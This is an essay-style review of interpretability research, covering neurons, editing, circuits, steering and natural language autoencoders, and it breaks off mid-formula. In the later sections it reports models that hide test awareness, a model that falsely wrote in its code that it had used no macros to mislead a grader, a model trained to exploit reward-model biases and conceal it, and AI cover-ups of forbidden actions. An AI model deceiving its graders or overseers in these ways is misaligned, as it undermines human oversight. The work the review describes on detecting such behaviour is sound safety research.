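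cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's report on its model Mythos 5.2, for which an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge found that internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, readers can't tell whether the audits made the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

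Researchers could try to find out by adapting Freund's method. They would run a model on pairs of prompts that differ only in a sign that the situation is a test, compare the behaviour and the activations, and then intervene on the activations that differ, as Anthropic did when it steered Claude Sonnet 4.5. A malware analyst who finds the instruction that checks for a sandbox can disable it and be fairly confident that the program will behave as it would on a victim's computer. But a network may recognise a test from many weak clues at once, so researchers who suppress one activation pattern can't assume they have suppressed them all.

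## What complete access to a network makes easy and what stays hard

Researchers who want to switch off a model's recognition that it is being tested have better access to the model than any biologist has to an animal. If they have the weights, they can record every neuron, read every connection and change anything. Chris Olah listed these advantages in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (March 2021) and urged the field to exploit them "as ruthlessly as possible". Most of his examples were image networks. Today's chatbots are language models, which lack some of the advantages, and researchers have since met difficulties that better access doesn't solve.

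### Olah's six advantages

Researchers can record every neuron's response in an artificial network to as many inputs as they like, without noise, and return to the same neurons the next day. This holds for language models too, although the volume of data is large. Recording all of the about 459,000 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, over a million words would produce roughly 900 gigabytes of data.

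Researchers also know the strength and sign of every connection, which the worm's wiring diagram left out. But some connections in a language model depend on the input. Parts called attention heads copy information from earlier words to later ones, and how much a head copies from each word varies with the text. The weights set the rule for this, but researchers have to run the model to see which words a head connects.

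Olah thought people underrated the benefit of shared weights. InceptionV1 uses the same edge detector at every position in an image, so anyone who understands one copy understands thousands. By Olah's estimate, this leaves only about 1,000 different neurons in the network's early layers, compared with about 150 million in the human brain's first visual area. A language model likewise uses the same neurons for every word of a text, but Llama-3.1-8B still has 459,000, too many for people to study one by one. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, therefore trained a language model to describe every neuron in the chat version. On automated tests, its descriptions were about as good as a human expert's.

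Olah's fourth advantage is that researchers can generate an input to investigate what a neuron detects. A neuron that responds to dogs may be detecting a whole head, an ear or a patch of fur. In an image network, researchers can start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to make the neuron respond more strongly. Whatever appears in the final picture is there because it excited the neuron, so if only an eye appears, that suggests the neuron detects eyes.

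This method is harder to use on language models because words can't be changed by small amounts the way a pixel's brightness can. Researchers can use AI agents instead. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had agents experiment on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model, and describe them in words. New text guided by these descriptions activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word fragments.

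Ablation and editing are as easy in language models as in image networks. Olah's examples included an image generator that stopped drawing trees after researchers switched off some of its neurons, and a game-playing program that could no longer detect one type of enemy but kept its other skills.

Finally, everyone can study the same network. Olah and colleagues all knew neuron 4c:447 of InceptionV1 as a car detector, whereas a neuroscientist who reports an interesting neuron soon loses access to it, and nobody else can examine it. Open language models offer the same benefit, and Choi and colleagues' database is one result. But outside researchers can't study most leading commercial models this way, because only the developers have the weights.

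### An appeal to neuroscientists

In a 2026 keynote given by video link, Olah asked neuroscientists for help. The keynote was at Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference in Lisbon with 1,366 attendees. A neuroscientist in the audience described the talk in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026). Olah argued that brains and language models both have neurons and that language models are easier to study, so if researchers can't understand a language model, they probably can't understand a brain either. Olah also said that people had "two to three years" to influence the effects of AI.

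The audience does not seem to have liked the talk. People applauded a hostile question, and some posted memes in the conference chat. The writer agreed with Olah's reasoning but thought that it missed the point of the conference. Scientists who want to study any intelligent system have mostly moved to AI, and those who remain want to understand animals. This account is one person's impression, and Olah asked the organisers not to put the talk online.

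Interpretability researchers can still learn from neuroscientists' mistakes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) drew on both fields to set out principles for inferring explanations from observations. Researchers should ask how much a result depends on how it was measured, and treat their choice of unit, such as a neuron or a feature, as a hypothesis. They should then establish separately whether the network uses the information they found, what job each part does and how the parts depend on one another. Finally, they should check what stays the same in other conditions or networks. Complete access makes each of these checks easier to run, but researchers still have to decide what to test.

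### Whether neurons are the right units

Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) still describes polysemanticity as widespread and a fundamental challenge to explaining single neurons.

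Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would supply better units, but two autoencoders can divide the same activations differently. Leask and colleagues, for example, split a feature for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", and both descriptions fit the activations. Hu and colleagues note that separately trained autoencoders can also differ in their individual features while their features as a group cover the same range of activations.

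Nick Cammarata, who studied the cat-and-car neuron with Olah, now thinks the field was wrong to give up on neurons. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) revisits the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, in which InceptionV1 seemed to spread "car" over several dog neurons. Cammarata never saw a second example of this and now reports that no later neuron recovers "car" from that combination.

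InceptionV1's last layer had also seemed hopeless because people could interpret almost none of its neurons. Cammarata blames flaws in the network's design, made worse by weak tools. After retraining the network at the same size and on the same data, but with ordinary design improvements, Cammarata could easily interpret 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons.

Cammarata also gives figures for the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". In preliminary audits, about 90% of the poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Many apparent mixtures arose because a neuron's job broadened during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

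*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) supports part of this argument by examining what neurons add to a model's output as well as what excites them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B looks polysemantic because it is active both in a question about password-cracking software and in one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the apostle. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

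The percentages depend on how researchers count, as Cammarata acknowledges. Someone who ignores weak activations, or treats similar phrases in two languages as one thing, will count more neurons as responding to only one thing. Tigges and colleagues, who work with Cammarata at Goodfire, used their descriptions of neurons to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. However, the comparison was with random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a similar subject. They also concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), Neel Nanda disputes Cammarata's claim.

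Even if neurons are legible, there may be too many for anyone to follow. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of their model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. That left 320 of 4,096 neurons active in each layer, but the result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports on 23 models with the same limit on the rise in error. Larger models needed more neurons for each word, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose about twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

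Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. In a language model, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers read. Linsefors expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need to save space is greatest, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference.

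The case for neurons is much stronger than it was in 2023, when an automated study that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable. That case is still weak support for certifying a model. If Cammarata's shares also held for Llama-3.1-8B, between 18,000 and 37,000 of its roughly 917,000 poles would remain unexplained.

### Songbirds and self-repair

Once researchers have chosen their units, they usually ablate some to find out what they do. This can mislead, as neuroscientists learned from songbirds. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a brain region immediately disrupted the birds' song. But when researchers destroyed the region permanently, the birds recovered their song. The sudden silencing had upset downstream circuits, which made the region look more essential to singing than it was.

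Language models compensate too, but much faster. When researchers ablate an attention head, later parts of the model often make up for some of the loss within the same calculation, without retraining. Researchers call this self-repair, and its extent varies across inputs. Suppose the correct answer has a score of 10, of which one head contributes 4. If later parts contribute 3 more when that head is ablated, the score falls only to 9 and the head looks unimportant.

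With a network, researchers can measure the head's direct contribution by holding all later parts at their pre-ablation values. The score then falls to 6. Nobody can hold the rest of a bird's brain fixed in this way.

A correct figure of 4 still doesn't show what the head does. It might raise the score of "Paris" by detecting that a question is about France, or by suppressing "London" as a rival answer. Hu and colleagues recommend working out what each explanation predicts and testing where the predictions differ. If the head only suppresses "London", ablating it should make no difference to questions where "London" was never a likely answer.

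Researchers may also need to disturb several parts together. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to remember which movement to make. When researchers briefly silenced the area that prepares the movement in one half of the brain, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced the area in both halves, the activity did not recover before it was time to move. This showed that each half could restore the other, which silencing one side alone could not have shown. *A Path Already Walked*, from a 2026 machine learning conference, argues that many important phenomena in language models also lie in the relations between parts. It proposes using tools from the study of brain networks and learning from that field's known failures, but reports no experiments.

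### Where a fact is and where to change it

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues built an editing method called ROME on the idea that the place to change a fact is the part of the model that stores it. To find that part, they gave OpenAI's GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it continues with "Seattle". They added noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" until the model no longer produced "Seattle", then restored the original activations one place at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Apart from places near the output, the activations that mattered most were in the middle layers, at the last part of the subject's name.

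ROME treats a set of weights in one of these layers as a memory that turns a key (the pattern for "Eiffel Tower") into a value (the pattern that leads to "Paris"). To move the tower to Rome, it changes the weights just enough for the old key to produce a new value. In a simplified version, the edit changes the output for any other key k by

change = (new value − old value) × (k · k\*) / (k\* · k\*)

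Here k\* is the key for the Eiffel Tower, and the dot product k · k\* measures how much the two keys overlap. If k\* is (1, 0) and the key for the Louvre is (0, 1), the overlap is 0 and the Louvre stays in Paris. If the tower's restaurant has the key (0.8, 0.6), it receives 80% of the change, as it should. But a nearby monument with the key (0.6, 0.8) would also receive 60%. The full method reduces such side effects by accounting for which keys are common.

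ROME worked well in Meng and colleagues' tests, and the edits often carried over to rephrased questions. This seemed to confirm that they had found where the facts were. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues tested that inference by editing facts at different layers of GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights. Knowing where restoring activations had the largest effect barely helped them predict which layer was best to edit. They could overwrite a fact in layers where tracing had found little sign of it.

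Successful editing is poor evidence about where a fact was stored, and the residual stream suggests why. Suppose the middle layers add 3 to the score for "Paris". An edit to an earlier layer that adds 10 to the score for "Rome" will change the answer, although the original fact is still in place. The gene-editing treatment Casgevy likewise controls sickle cell disease without correcting the faulty gene.

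Later researchers found that edits are often shallow. Roi Cohen and colleagues showed in 2023 that edited models often fail to update facts that follow from the new one. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example, should also place it in Italy. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that other teams had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

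Locating a fact can still help researchers edit it if they find the right mechanism. In 2024 Phillip Guo and colleagues separated the parts of a model that look up a fact from the parts that turn the result into an answer. Edits confined to the look-up parts held up better when the researchers rephrased the question or tried to train the old fact back into the model. There may be many such parts. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

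### Two circuits for one function

A circuit is a group of connected parts that together produce a behaviour. Several circuits in one network can produce the same behaviour, as a small invented network shows. It should answer "yes" when exactly one of its inputs, a and b, is 1, which is the XOR operation from the microprocessor's adders. It has four neurons:

h₁ = max(0, a + b)

h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)

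h₃ = max(0, a − b)

h₄ = max(0, b − a)

output = ½(h₁ − 2h₂) + ½(h₃ + h₄)

The network answers "yes" if the output is above ¼. The table gives the contribution of each pair of neurons:

| a | b | h₁ and h₂ | h₃ and h₄ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
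| 2 | 1 | −½ | ½ | 0 | no |

Either pair alone gives the correct answers for the four ordinary inputs. A researcher who ablates h₃ and h₄ still sees four correct answers, and may conclude that the network adds up its inputs and rejects a total of two. Another researcher ablates h₁ and h₂, also sees four correct answers, and concludes that the network checks whether its inputs differ.

The two explanations make different predictions when an input is 2, which neither researcher tried. Only the second explanation correctly predicts "yes" for 2 and 0, and only the first correctly predicts "no" for 2 and 1, so neither circuit alone explains the whole network.

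In the 2025 paper *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues found the same problem in small networks they had trained. They searched the networks for every possible explanation. One network trained on XOR contained 85 circuits that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each circuit had, on average, more than 500 interpretations as logic gates. Méloux and colleagues accept that researchers who only want to predict and control a network may not need a unique explanation. But an explanation that fits every test can still fail on a new input, as in the toy network, and developers who want to certify a model have to worry about those inputs.

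Looking inside a network can rule out some explanations that its behaviour alone can't. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, discuss an XOR task with a third input that also indicates the answer. When the third input differs a lot between "yes" and "no" cases, a trained network uses it directly, with two neurons. When it differs only slightly, the network solves the XOR problem with four neurons, one for each combination of inputs. Both networks answer correctly, but recordings of their neurons easily distinguish them. Whittington and Dorrell argue that single neurons in brains are informative for a related reason, because firing rates can't be negative and activity uses energy, which together favour neurons that each represent one thing.

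### The cost of searching for circuits

Researchers could reduce the number of candidates by looking for the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour. In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved that this search is NP-hard even for someone who knows every weight, whether the circuit must match the network on one given input or on every possible input. If P ≠ NP, which is widely believed but unproven, no method can always find the smallest circuit in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size, such as its cube.

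Their proof turns a known hard problem into a circuit search. Suppose someone wants to know whether a party includes k guests who all know each other. Adolfi and colleagues build a network with one neuron per guest, one per pair of acquaintances and two more. They set the weights so that a circuit of

k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2

neurons is enough to reproduce the output exactly when such a group exists. For four guests, that is 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 neurons. Anyone with a fast way to find the smallest circuit could therefore solve the party problem quickly for groups of any size, which nobody knows how to do.

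The result applies to AI researchers as much as to human ones. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that approximate versions of the search are infeasible in general. But these results, like the proofs about perfect virus detectors, concern the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues designed their networks to be hard, and training may produce networks with more regular circuits. Researchers can also settle for a circuit that is larger than necessary. Still, the proofs show that full access alone doesn't guarantee that a network is easy to reverse-engineer.

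### Which of biology's obstacles remain

People who study a network can read it in full and rerun it from the same starting point, so they don't face the missing data and unreliable responses that troubled the worm's researchers. Unlike medical researchers, they also don't have to wait long for a safe way to intervene.

Some other obstacles become easier to overcome. A large model has far too many neurons for people to study by hand, but AI agents can run the experiments. Self-repair can distort the results of an ablation, as recovery does in an animal, but researchers can freeze the later layers and measure how much self-repair changed the result.

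Neuroscientists with perfect instruments would still have to choose the right units, work out what each part does, decide where to intervene and choose between explanations that fit the same data. Interpretability researchers face all of these problems now. They can often get around them by trial and error when they only want to fix a known fault, but trial and error is much less help to a developer who has to vouch for a model's behaviour on untested inputs.

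## What interpretability has delivered so far

Interpretability researchers can already correct some known faults in a model by trial and error, and their tools for finding new faults are improving. By the yardstick used for the older sciences, their instrument dates from about 2015, when researchers at Google introduced feature visualisation, the method of adjusting a picture until it excites a chosen neuron. The other two dates are still open. Researchers have explained many small mechanisms but no whole model, and they can't yet use these tools to change a broad trait such as honesty without serious side effects. These are the main steps so far:

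| Year | Result | What researchers gained |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Feature visualisation in image networks | A view of what excites a neuron |
| 2020 | The car detector in InceptionV1 | An explanation of one small part |
| 2024 | Over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of them for the Golden Gate Bridge | A longer list of parts, and a change with obvious side effects |
| 2025 | Circuits in a commercial language model | Explanations of single answers |
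| 2025 | Steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A repaired safety test |
| 2026 | Natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens | Activations translated into words |

The circuits come closest to mechanistic understanding. Amodei gives the example of a model naming the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with "capital" to activate Austin. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", as the explanation predicted. But the method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each explanation covered one answer to one prompt.

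### Where simpler tools did better

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It expected a probe built from a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe on the raw activations. In March 2025 the team published a test of this that used probes to detect prompts with harmful intent.

The ordinary probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompt missing from its training data. A probe limited to one autoencoder feature failed to fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features fitted the data well but did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse on activations rebuilt by the autoencoder, which suggests that the autoencoder discarded information about harmful intent.

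That result came from one task, but Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 using 113 classification datasets. Autoencoder probes sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a toolkit of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results.

Steering has a simple competitor too, since a user can just ask the model to behave differently. In January 2025 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues compared ways of getting two of Google's Gemma models to bring a chosen concept into their answers. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction and whether it read fluently. The team combined the scores like this:

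overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0, so a method gets no credit for incoherent text about the right subject. Prompting averaged about 0.9. Steering with autoencoder features averaged less than 0.2, slightly worse than steering with the plain difference between activations with and without the concept.

Some of this failure came from choosing the wrong features. Later in 2025, Dana Arad and colleagues made autoencoder steering two to three times as effective by choosing features by their effect on the output rather than by the inputs that activate them. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour. Prompting also can't replace steering in every case. For example, a developer can write "this is not a test" in a prompt, but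 a model that already treats the prompt as a likely test may discount that sentence.

Shone and Dunlap found that single neurons, which need no extra training, usually detected harmful text better than keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also found that steering models with single neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

The DeepMind team blames its slow progress partly on what it measured. For months it worked on making autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately from fewer features, without knowing how accurate the reconstructions needed to be or how a given error would affect practical use. It learned more once it tested the autoencoders on tasks where another method could beat them. The team still considers them useful for finding things nobody thought to look for, which a probe can't do because somebody has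 to choose its target first.

### Hendrycks and Hiscott's critique

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott published their essay in AI Frontiers in May 2025, two months after the DeepMind results. They treat the autoencoders as the latest in a series of disappointments. In 2021, for example, researchers found a neuron in BERT that seemed to respond to one clear kind of sentence, but on another dataset it responded most strongly to different kinds. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that handled one task. When the team slightly changed the task's format, those parts explained less of the model's performance.

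They also make an argument based on size. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte. A usable explanation would therefore have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. If such a short text could capture what the model does, they argue, nobody would have needed such a large model. A shorter explanation has to leave out the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

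The size argument is a reason to doubt that a model can be summarized completely, but many useful explanations cover only one fault and fit in a sentence. The point about rare cases is harder to answer, because a developer who wants to certify a model needs to know about exactly the cases that a short explanation omits.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start from whole representations, meaning patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering. They note that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that single components matter less than how they are organised. Hendrycks and colleagues have used the approach to make models more honest and harder to attack. When DeepMind announced its change of direction, Hendrycks called the outcome "entirely foreseeable".

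Their judgement that the returns from interpretability were "roughly nonexistent" looks too harsh eighteen months later. But one of the most useful results since then, the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5, used a whole pattern of activations, as they recommended.

### Steering without a mechanism

Researchers find the activation pattern for a concept by running the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and subtracting one set of activations from the other. Suppose a layer has three neurons, with activations of (3, 1, 4) when the prompt mentions a test and (1, 1, 3) when it doesn't. The pattern for "test" is then (2, 0, 1). To steer against it at half strength, researchers subtract (1, 0, 0.5) from the layer's activations while the model processes a different prompt.

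The example also shows where side effects come from. If the first neuron also helps to represent fiction, the same subtraction makes the model treat a story a little more like a factual report. Researchers can see that the behaviour changed, but they need further tests to learn what else changed.

Anthropic's researchers used simple steering to raise Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to about 8%, without knowing how the model recognised a test. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), simple steering worked better here than more complex methods.

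Anthropic's researchers did the same with Claude Opus 4.6 and later checked whether the steering had affected what they intended. They had run nine alignment tests at gradually increasing steering strengths. In six of them, the model showed almost no sign of recognising a test even without steering. In the other three, stronger steering steadily reduced both the model's written mentions of being tested and a separate measure taken from its activations. They kept the added pattern to at most a tenth of the usual size of the model's activations, because the answers generally stayed coherent at that strength. This makes the Sonnet result more believable, though steering can still have subtler side effects when the answers are coherent.

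In April 2026 Anthropic reported patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent emotion concepts and influence what the model writes. The researchers showed this by intervening on the patterns, which is better evidence than a probe could provide. The result doesn't show that the model feels anything. It also doesn't give developers control over the model, because a concept such as fear or calm is relevant to many conversations, and adjusting it to prevent a particular fault would probably change the model's behavior in other conversations too.

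### Activations translated into sentences

Researchers who use autoencoder features still have to work out what each feature means and how several fit together. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that the outputs of such tools "don't speak for themselves". In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues therefore replaced the list of features with ordinary text.

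The method starts with two copies of the model being studied. The first copy receives the activations at one point in a text and writes a description of them. The second copy is trained to rebuild the activations from that description alone. As with a sparse autoencoder, training minimizes the difference between the original and rebuilt activations.

The team scores the result with the same kind of measure as the R² that fell below 0 for the worm's wiring diagram. The copies first learn from another Claude model's summaries of texts, which brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

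This training doesn't reward truth or even readability, so the two copies could have developed a private code. To check, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The second copy still rebuilt the activations almost as well, so it seems to rely on the ordinary meaning of the words.

False statements are the bigger problem. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the first copy named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. The descriptions are more often right about themes than about details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. The team could measure accuracy only for claims about the text, because claims about the model's internal reasoning have no known answer to check against.

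The method has nevertheless helped in real audits. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The method's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, as if the model had identified the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers suspected that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

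In another case, they gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator, and a trace of how the features influenced one another supported this. The readout supplied a hypothesis, and the researchers needed a more mechanistic method to test it. They didn't need one for the language fault because they could check the training data directly.

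A third case came from Claude Mythos Preview during training. The model was told not to use macros, but it used one and added a line to its program saying it had used none. It wrote nothing about its reasons, but the descriptions mentioned misleading a grader.

### Measuring suspicion of a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the descriptions to estimate how often Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested without writing so. They took 50 random points from each answer and counted the answer as "aware" if the description of at least one point referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of answers were aware by this measure. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it might be in a test.

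For comparison, they checked 50 real coding sessions and found two "aware" ones, both about designing tests. With only 50 sessions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation that scores slightly above 5% may be no different from ordinary use. False alarms can also add up, because each answer is checked at 50 points. If each description had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 5% of answers would count as aware (1 − 0.999⁵⁰).

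Better evidence comes from changing the conditions. Steering the model towards the idea of a test raised the measure on all six evaluations the team tried, and steering away lowered it. When the team made the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same in every case. The measure therefore tracks how strongly the model represents being tested, but its absolute level means little. In a test that gives the model a reason to blackmail an engineer, the measure was lower than the share of answers in which the model wrote about being tested, because the randomly chosen points had often missed the short passage where it did so.

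### An audit with a known answer

For a harder trial, the team used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately corrupted. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford paper on 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to answers that advise seeing a doctor. Those researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so.

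AI agents had to find the cause. Those with natural language autoencoders could do so without seeing any training data, which the team had not reliably achieved with earlier tools. Typically, an agent asked for a recipe, noticed unexpected chocolate in it and found a description of it as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any combination of tools. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connects the biases.

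However, the new tool did not help the agents find many more of the 47 behaviours, and agents that could search the documents about the invented paper did well without the tool. The result also depended on the choice of layer. The team used a layer where earlier researchers had already located a feature for reward-model bias, and the descriptions from a later layer never mentioned reward models. Auditors of an ordinary model don't know the answer in advance, so they would have to try several layers.

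Researchers can also use these descriptions to steer the model. They edit the text, have the second copy turn the original and edited versions into activations, and add the difference to the model's own activations. When they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a half-finished rhyme, the model ended its line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, and some of the lines were garbled. The method is therefore better for checking a hypothesis than for controlling a model.

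*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that natural language autoencoders provide neither understanding nor dependable monitoring, because nobody can trace which part of the activations produced a given sentence and the tool may invent the thoughts it is supposed to detect. That is a good reason not to act on a description alone. But the malformed training data were real, and an unreliable source of hypotheses can still be valuable when they are easy to check.

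### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which reads out single concepts instead of writing sentences. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each later number in a calculation changes when an earlier number changes slightly. The researchers compute these tables at many positions in texts and use their average to translate a middle layer's activations into the words those activations tend to promote.

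Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that a few positions produce very noisy tables, which distort the average. Suppose one entry is 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 at three positions and 6.5 at a fourth. The average is 2, although 0.5 would be a much better summary. Their improved version, the J++ lens, sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate table for each cluster and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, it mostly discards the bad clusters. In their tests, the new lens more reliably showed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, such as "Texas" in the question about Dallas. They describe the work as preliminary.

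The lens needs only one fixed calculation per layer, so it should take much less compute than running a second language model. It can return irrelevant words, though it can't produce a made-up explanation. Like a probe, it shows that a concept is present, but not how the model arrived at it or whether the model will act on it. Shone and Dunlap have already used it to help choose neurons for steering and detection.

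### Why two laboratories changed course

On 1 December 2025 the Google DeepMind team announced that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. Its reasons were that AI had advanced quickly enough to create new problems that interpretability researchers could work on directly, and that the field's successes had come from very incomplete knowledge of models, while near-complete explanations still seemed far away. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda said that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn’t really panned out". The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, describes the most ambitious version of the field as "probably dead".

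The team now starts from a task with a measurable result that would count as progress towards safer AI. It tries the simplest methods first, including prompting the model and reading its written reasoning, and develops a new method only if those fail. It still does some basic research, in which people follow their curiosity for a limited time and then test their findings on a practical task. The team doesn't think others should stop trying to reverse-engineer networks.

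In the discussion under the announcement, one commenter objected that this way of choosing projects would have been useless to Newton or Darwin, who could not have predicted what their theories would be good for. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. The history of restriction enzymes supports the first commenter, because biologists discovered them while studying how bacteria resist viruses and were not trying to make insulin. Unlike those biologists, however, the DeepMind team believes it has a deadline.

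Anthropic followed a year later, when Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026 that its interpretability team had moved away from its long-term plan to decompose models into parts and explain how the parts interact. The team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that developers may soon learn less from a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The other is that there are a growing number of incidents to investigate, including cyberattacks by AI models on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was responding to when it acted. Lindsey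 also wants to predict how training will shape future models, and the team is continuing basic research on how models think and generalise.

The two teams changed course for different reasons. DeepMind's was disappointed with its tools, while Anthropic's found that other safety researchers increasingly needed them.

OpenAI has meanwhile shown interest in a more ambitious approach. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, the company held talks in 2026 with the interpretability start-up Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata. Cammarata believes that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of weights, and wants AI agents to study the neurons and circuits directly and very quickly. If that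 works, DeepMind's team may have given up on complete explanations when they were about to become feasible.

### Finding a fault and ruling one out

The results are already useful for alignment science. The researchers who traced the Russian answers to faulty training data could remove the cause instead of only suppressing the symptom. Steering Sonnet 4.5 kept an evaluation from giving false reassurance. Neither result required a full explanation, and in the first case the researchers could confirm the diagnosis independently.

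Anthropic used its "microscope" to find that a model tricked into discussing a dangerous subject had detected the danger well before it was able to change course, but conceded that researchers can often study the same problems with other methods. The case for interpretability is therefore strongest when a model's words are missing or can't be trusted, as with the macro.

Deployment assurance requires more. In a passage that Henry (2026) quotes in *Whatever the Odds*, Nanda hopes that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". How little depends on the share of faults that an audit would find. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous hidden fault, and an audit never raises a false alarm. After a clean result,

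chance of a fault = 0.1 × (1 − share found) / [0.1 × (1 − share found) + 0.9]

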